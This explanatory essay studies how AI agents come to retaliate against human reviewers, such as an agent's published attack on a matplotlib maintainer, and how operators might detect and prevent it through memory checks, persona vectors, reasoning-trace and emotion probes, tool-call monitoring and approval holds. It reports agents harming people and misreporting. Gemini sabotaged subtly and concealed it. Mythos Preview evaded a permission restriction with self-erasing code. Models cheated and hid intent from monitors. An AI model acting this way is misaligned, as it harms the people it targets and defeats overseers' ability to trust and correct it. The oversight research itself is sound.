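Claude cooperated only 41% of the time when it didn't apologise, so its apologies at least helped predict cooperation. They may not have caused it, since the model chose when to apologise. Mistral's apologies were much less predictive. When it had cooperated and its partner had defected, both copies apologised and then defected in all 30 trials without any earlier history.

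Adding one remembered round changed that result. Mistral's two copies then cooperated in 103 of 480 trials. Almost all of those 103 were among the 120 trials where the remembered round had been cooperative, so most trials with that history ended in cooperation. Because the researchers chose the histories, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the link between apologies and cooperation. A memory of good relations can therefore help an agent recover from a bad encounter.

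Remembering an unreturned apology can also make an agent less likely to apologise again. After defecting against a cooperative partner, Claude apologised about 70% of the time if both copies had apologised in the remembered round, but only 23% of the time if only Claude had. This suggests that a note about MJ Rathbun's apology should also mention that Shambaugh had offered it grace.

An apology that involves a sacrifice isn't always more reliable. In a second experiment, an agent could take on some of its partner's penalty. After GPT-5.5 defected and then took on some of the penalty, both copies cooperated in all 29 cases. With Claude, both copies cooperated in 3 of 14 cases when the defector took on some of the penalty and in 9 of 16 when it didn't.

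An agent can also make amends by deleting the memory, but this can erase the lesson too. Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent. Shapira and colleagues report that when one of them, Alex, objected, Ash apologised and removed the researchers' names and details from its memory files, but refused to delete its main memory file entirely. Ash's claim that the record was gone was misleading, because the names were still in the context of the current session. A later session would no longer have had the names, but it might also have lacked the reason not to publish such a list again.

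### Remedies

Neutral wording would help in a memory file, as it would in a session's summary. A note could also link to the thread and label anything about the reviewer's motive as a guess. The results for transcripts give some support to keeping the original words. On single-item tasks, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely 4 to 20 times as often with notes as with transcripts. On tasks where the agent applied a batch of decisions, transcripts could be just as harmful as notes.

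Careful wording may not be enough, however. Liang and colleagues found that notes with a fairly narrow scope still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest ones. They suggest, but haven't tested, training models to record who gave a permission and for which task, and having the harness ask the user before the agent takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. For a grievance, the equivalent would be to require approval before the agent publishes anything about a person named in its memory.

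Expiry dates on memory notes would limit how often an old accusation can do harm. As an invented example, suppose an accusing note gives each encounter with the reviewer a 2% chance of leading to an attack. Over 50 encounters, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the note expires after five encounters, the chance is about 10%. The expiry date should be set from the original event, because otherwise an agent that rewrites the note after every encounter would keep extending it. No experiment seems to have tested expiry dates for grievances.

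Zhang and colleagues propose labelling each memory with its source and running background checks in a separate context, but they didn't test either measure. They did test web search, and with it the highest rate at which false claims affected a new session fell from 76% to 42%. Search can correct a claim about a software version much more easily than one about a reviewer's motives.

An operator can also stop the agent from editing its persona file. Wilson and colleagues did this with their Moltbook agents to prevent the kind of drift Shambaugh had described. They had no comparison group that could edit the file, so their study doesn't show how much drift this prevented. An operator who instead reviews each edit can allow useful changes, but has to notice when several small ones add up to drift. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes another agent harness, acknowledges that its developers have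 no way to detect such drift.

Restoring an old persona file may not restore the old behaviour. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) replaced an agent's cautious self-description with a decisive one, let the agent build up memories, and then restored the cautious one. The agent's score for decisive behaviour was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the change remained ((5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0)).

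The test used one older model and five tasks. Its users had also repeatedly asked for speed and confidence, so the memories might have made even an agent with the original persona more decisive. Either way, an operator who deletes "Don't stand down" from the persona file should also remove "Fight back" from memory, then test the agent with a mock refusal in a new session.

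## Detecting escalation before the agent acts

An operator who first learns of an attack from the published post can only take the post down. A useful warning has to come earlier, from the agent's files, reasoning, activations or tool calls.

| Where a warning could appear | When it would have come in the matplotlib case | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona file | Before the agent started work | The operator |
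| Memory notes | Between sessions, perhaps too late for the first attack | The operator |
| Reasoning trace | In the half hour between the closure and the post | The model's developer, and the operator if the provider shows it |
| Activations | Just before the agent began its reply | Anyone with the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model |
| Preparatory tool calls | When the agent looked through Scott Shambaugh's past work | The operator, through the harness |

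### Scoring the persona file

Anyone can search a persona file for lines that flatter the agent or tell it not to back down, but this test is unreliable because readers found MJ Rathbun's file tame.

With access to the weights, a researcher can instead measure how the file affects the model. Runjin Chen and others introduced a method for this in 2025, based on persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, made such vectors for a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B. For each trait, another model wrote five pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite. Llama answered 40 questions under each prompt. The researchers kept the replies that showed the intended behaviour, averaged the activations over each group, and subtracted:

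persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite.

To score a new system prompt, they took the activations at its last token, a, and measured how far they point along the persona vector, b:

score = (a · b) ÷ ‖b‖.

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and ‖b‖ is the length of b. For example, if b is (3, 4), its length is 5. A file that produces activations of (2, 1) then scores (6 + 4) ÷ 5 = 2, while one that produces (1, 0) scores 0.6. These scores, available before the model writes anything, show that the first file points the model more strongly towards the trait.

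To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had a model write prompts meant to elicit each trait at a level from 1 to 5. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five traits, including toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. These figures show that the score reflects the level a prompt was meant to elicit, but not that the model's replies will match it. The figures are also somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same prompts to choose which layer of the model to measure.

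The method might work poorly on a file like MJ Rathbun's. Its scores were reliable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences, and short prompts scored higher than long ones with the same meaning.

Karny and colleagues also asked 80 people to design a chatbot and predict its traits. Their predictions differed from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. People who saw the scores trusted their chatbot more but didn't revise their prompts more often, so showing operators a score might only reassure them.

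A mock refusal tests what the agent does when its contribution is rejected. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, recommend running each pressure scenario alongside a calm version, which here means accepting the same contribution.

They also recommend scoring an agent's style separately from its decisions. They asked the same model, playing two different characters, what to do about a coworker who takes credit for the user's work. Both characters advised a calm conversation, but only the sceptical one also advised documenting evidence before escalating. That advice is sensible, and two characters are a tiny sample, but the persona changed the plan as well as the tone. A check for rude language would have missed the difference.

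A handful of mock refusals is too small a test. At the 6.8% attack rate in the earlier invented example, an agent would get through ten refusals without attacking about 49% of the time (0.932¹⁰).

### Watching the memory files

A harness can compare each new version of an agent's memory file with the last one and flag any sentence that names a person. A human reviewer or another model then has to decide whether the sentence records an event or guesses at a motive. This method doesn't require access to the agent's weights.

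The check works best against a second attack, because the agent may not have saved anything before the first. That may have been the case with MJ Rathbun, which published its accusation about half an hour after the closure. The check also misses saved lessons that don't name anyone, such as "Fight back".

### Reading the reasoning trace

A second model can read an agent's reasoning trace as it appears and stop the agent if the trace contains a plan to harm someone. In the sabotage case that Lynch and colleagues describe, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote "The key, then, is to intervene subtly" before it changed anything. It later left the change out of its report to the team, so a monitor reading the trace would have had more information than the team.

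*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for monitoring a model's written reasoning. The model must write out its reasoning and need to do so for hard problems. The reasoning must be readable, and it must reflect what the model computes. The monitor must recognise harmful plans, and the reasoning must reveal more than the agent's actions alone.

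Recent models meet these conditions less well. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning when it released the model in September 2026. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still found its reasoning legible and informative. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

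One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, tested models on over 30,000 questions without letting them reason in text. GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person just over three minutes, and that task length had doubled roughly every year. Their median forecast was more than seven minutes by 2028. OpenAI has since described the range of tasks that GPT-6 Astra can do without written reasoning as "greatly expanded", so the forecast may be too low.

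An angry person probably needs much less than three minutes to decide to attack a reviewer. A model could therefore make the same decision without leaving any sign of it in the trace, although it would still have to write the post.

A readable trace can also be wrong about the model's reasons. In the experiment with hints described earlier, models defended the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Lynch and colleagues treat traces cautiously because they may not be faithful to the process that produced the action. If a developer penalises a model for writing about bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of the trace and act on them anyway, so it is risky to use a monitor's alarms as a training signal.

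Traces can still be useful. OpenAI has said that its trace monitor, had it been running, would probably have detected its agents' unauthorised activity in a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

A trace may help less in detecting a public attack than secret sabotage, because a monitor can read the hostile post before it goes out. The trace is more useful earlier, when it may show whether an agent is reading a reviewer's past decisions to improve its code or to find something to use against him. But an operator who rents a model may not have the raw trace. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders access, but acknowledge that competitors could use the traces to train their own models.

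### Readings taken before the reply

Activations can provide a warning before the model has written any reasoning, as a probe did in the hint experiment.

The timing of a probe reading affects how well it predicts the emotion in the reply. Anthropic's researchers tested eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in Claude's reply, such as a complaint about a useless answer. Probe readings at the last token before the reply correlated at 0.87 with readings during the reply's first 20 tokens, while readings at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.59.

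*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports a similar result for personas from a small preliminary experiment. While a model processed the user's words, its position on the Assistant Axis hardly depended on the character it had been playing. The character showed up in the activations only while the model wrote. A probe run while an agent reads a reviewer's comment may therefore mostly measure the reviewer's words, so it is better to run the probe just before the agent starts to write.

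These correlations concern the tone of a reply, but an operator needs to predict harm. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the axis described earlier, comes closer to that. It tested models in character by pairing each of 2,750 opening exchanges with 440 different harmful requests. The model's position on the axis in the first exchange correlated with its rate of harmful replies in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, so position explained about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

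The result is moderate because characters equally far from the Assistant can differ in how harmful they are. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful replies. In Gemma 2 27B, the five characters least like the Assistant were the fool, the zealot, the poet, the hoarder and the narcissist. An agent that is proud of itself and devoted to a cause resembles both the zealot and the narcissist, so it might well set off an alarm based on this distance, but a poet would too.

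Vectors for particular traits should be more precise. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses persona vectors to audit open models for 53 traits, nine of which concern agents, including "opportunistic" and "autonomous". For retaliation, the obvious vector to try would be one for vindictiveness. Researchers would have to test whether it predicts what agents do after being rejected, because a vindictive tone may never lead to an attack.

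An alarm also needs a normal range for comparison, and short chats may give the wrong one. The coding conversations in which Lu and colleagues saw little drift had at most 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 models in real coding sessions with thousands of steps and found that they drifted. The paper reports broken formatting rules and longer output and doesn't mention hostility, but this drift could still shift the alarm's readings.

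### Emotion probes as an alarm

Anthropic suggests tracking emotion vectors while a model is in use and examining its output more closely when desperation or panic spikes. Because the same signal might precede many kinds of misconduct, this could help catch some that nobody anticipated.

The best evidence for the idea comes from coding tasks that Claude could not complete honestly. The "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt and spiked when Claude considered cheating. When the researchers strengthened this vector, Claude cheated more, and in some cases its reasoning still read as composed and methodical. Weakening the "calm" vector also increased cheating, but the text was full of outbursts in capital letters. A monitor that flagged agitated language would have caught the cheating accompanied by outbursts but missed the cases where the reasoning stayed composed.

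For the same reason, Anthropic advises against training models to hide emotional language. Such training might leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to conceal things more generally.

An alarm based on emotion vectors can still miss the moment when the agent does harm. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses an episode in which Claude Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose while the model struggled, then fell when it settled on a trick that made the problem trivial. After a brief spike of doubt, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it presented an incorrect proof. If retaliation follows the same course, the readings could look worst while the agent is still deciding and normal by the time it publishes.

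Peiris thinks the vectors may track the model's situation, such as having few options left, and match emotions only because people describe such situations in emotional terms. This account and Anthropic's both fit most of the published results, but they differ on whether emotion probes would detect a model that is calmly hiding something.

The Mythos Preview system card describes two cases that could help settle this. In one, the model got around a restriction on its permissions using code that then erased itself. In the other, it widened a confidence interval so that its result would look less suspicious. Anthropic analysed both with other tools that look inside the model and found features for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but the card gives no emotion readings for either. Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on both cases, because flat readings would show that an emotion alarm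 can miss deliberate deception.

An alarm for anger may also give a high reading because the reviewer, rather than the agent, is angry, and it may miss an agent that attacks while calm.

### Preparatory tool calls

MJ Rathbun researched Shambaugh before attacking him. Such research requires tool calls, and the harness runs every one of them, so the operator can log or stop them no matter which model the agent uses.

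One approach is to compare each tool call with the task. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes three kinds of misaligned call. The agent may choose the wrong tool, for example by proposing to send money when the user asked it to request $30. It may choose a suitable tool but fill in details that the user's request doesn't support. Or it may act on an assumption that the user never stated.

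Checking only which tool the agent chose would probably have missed the February attack, because the agent's job included reading GitHub and writing a blog. Checking the details might have caught it, since fixing bugs doesn't require personal information about a reviewer. Checking for unstated assumptions would have been hard, because the operator's instructions left nearly everything to the agent.

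Probes can also examine the activations behind a tool call. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that simple probes can detect faulty tool calls, including types of error absent from the probes' training data. But a search for damaging information about a reviewer is a valid call, so a probe for errors would probably not flag it.

Research into a reviewer is also weak evidence by itself, since a careful contributor reads past decisions to learn what a project accepts. The evidence is stronger if the reviewer has just refused the agent and its search extends beyond the project. Even then, the operator may have only minutes to respond, and an agent that attacks without research gives no warning.

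### Asking the agent or another model

Asking the agent whether it resents the reviewer would be easy, but its answer may not predict what it does. Brennan and Cheong cite research in which models' answers to personality questionnaires changed with slight rewording and did not predict their behaviour.

Okada and colleagues found a similar gap in November 2026. After each round of the food-gathering game, their agents divided the credit or blame between themselves and their partner. People who took more than a fair share of the credit tended to give less weight to their partner's interests, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). In the agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it nearly vanished once the researchers controlled for how far apart the two partners' choices were. The researchers warn against relying on self-reports for oversight. All their agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, so other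 models may differ.

Specific questions about actions can work better. In the sabotage case, Gemini admitted what it had done when its project lead asked about unreported changes. But the lead asked after the sabotage, and an operator needs an answer before the agent acts.

A separate model could judge the agent's transcript instead, but Lynch and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes knowingly mislabel a transcript when they share the agent's cause.

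### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate alarm will mostly be wrong if retaliation is rare. The share of alarms that are true is

(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

Sensitivity is the share of bad sessions that set off the alarm, and the base rate is the share of checked sessions that are bad. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the alarm has 90% sensitivity and goes off in 1% of harmless sessions, and that one session in 10,000 ends in retaliation. The operator of a large service could check all of a million sessions, or only the 1,000 in which a refusal led the agent to research the person responsible. Suppose that 5% of those 1,000 end in retaliation.

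| | Check every session | Check only the risky sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions checked | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad sessions among them | 100 | 50 |
| True alarms | 90 | 45 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9.5 on average |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.9% | 83% |

With the same detector, a reviewer reads about 112 alarms for each real case when checking every session, and about 1.2 when checking only the risky ones. But the narrower check catches 45 of the 100 bad sessions instead of 90, because half of the bad sessions fall outside the risky group.

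The 83% figure is probably too high. Every session in the risky group contains a refusal and some research into a person, so even harmless sessions resemble the start of an attack. If the false-alarm rate in this group is 10% instead of 1%, only 32% of the alarms are true.

Whether that is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. Shutting down the agent every time would be wasteful if two in three alarms are false, but delaying a blog post by an hour does little harm.

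### What an alarm should trigger

The most direct response is to hold public posts for approval. The harness can do this without the model's cooperation, and the person approving a post can read it before it goes out. The hold has to cover anything posted through the agent's accounts, as well as any tool labelled "publish", because MJ Rathbun did everything through GitHub's command-line tool.

An approval hold also depends on the operator reading the posts. MJ Rathbun's operator, who had told the agent not to ask, would probably have approved anything. Operators would have fewer posts to read if holds applied only to those naming someone who recently refused the agent. No published trial seems to have measured how often such holds prevent an attack.

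The harness could also restart the agent in a fresh context. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the Assistant Axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message. A restarted agent that reads the same refusal might therefore react the same way, especially with the same persona file. This is another reason to give it a neutral summary instead of the original thread.

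The third option is to let the agent leave the exchange. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) had three open models continue real conversations and gave them a way to leave. The models left 0.28% to 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and how the researchers offered the exit. Ensign and colleagues estimated a realistic range of 0.06% to 7%, after adjusting for false positives and for a tendency to leave more often when another model had written the earlier replies.

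The models' reasons for leaving conversations included abuse, harmful requests and correction by the user. The Qwen model sometimes acknowledged a valid correction, expressed doubt about its ability to give accurate information, and left. Leaving is a much better response to criticism than attacking, but an agent that leaves whenever someone corrects it will get little done.

A model can forget an exit tool or phrase that the harness described at the start of a long session. Asking the model directly whether it wants to leave avoids this, but that method produced false positives and takes more computing time. An alarm could reduce that time by prompting the question only when there are signs of trouble.

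Companies have already given chat models ways to leave a conversation. Ensign and colleagues describe an early Bing chatbot that was told to end the conversation whenever it was in a confrontation with the user, and users complained that it did so too often. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 received a tool for ending conversations, with instructions to use it only as a last resort after many attempts to redirect the user. A similar last-resort rule would keep a coding agent in an argument longer than is useful, since the agent can always find another project.

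Ensign and colleagues speculate that AI systems are more likely to act out in situations that conflict with their preferences. If so, letting them leave might help, but the researchers didn't test whether leaving prevents retaliation. They studied models in chats, where leaving ends the interaction, whereas MJ Rathbun could have left the matplotlib thread and still published the attack on its own blog. To prevent this, the harness would also have to block further posts about the reviewer after the agent leaves.
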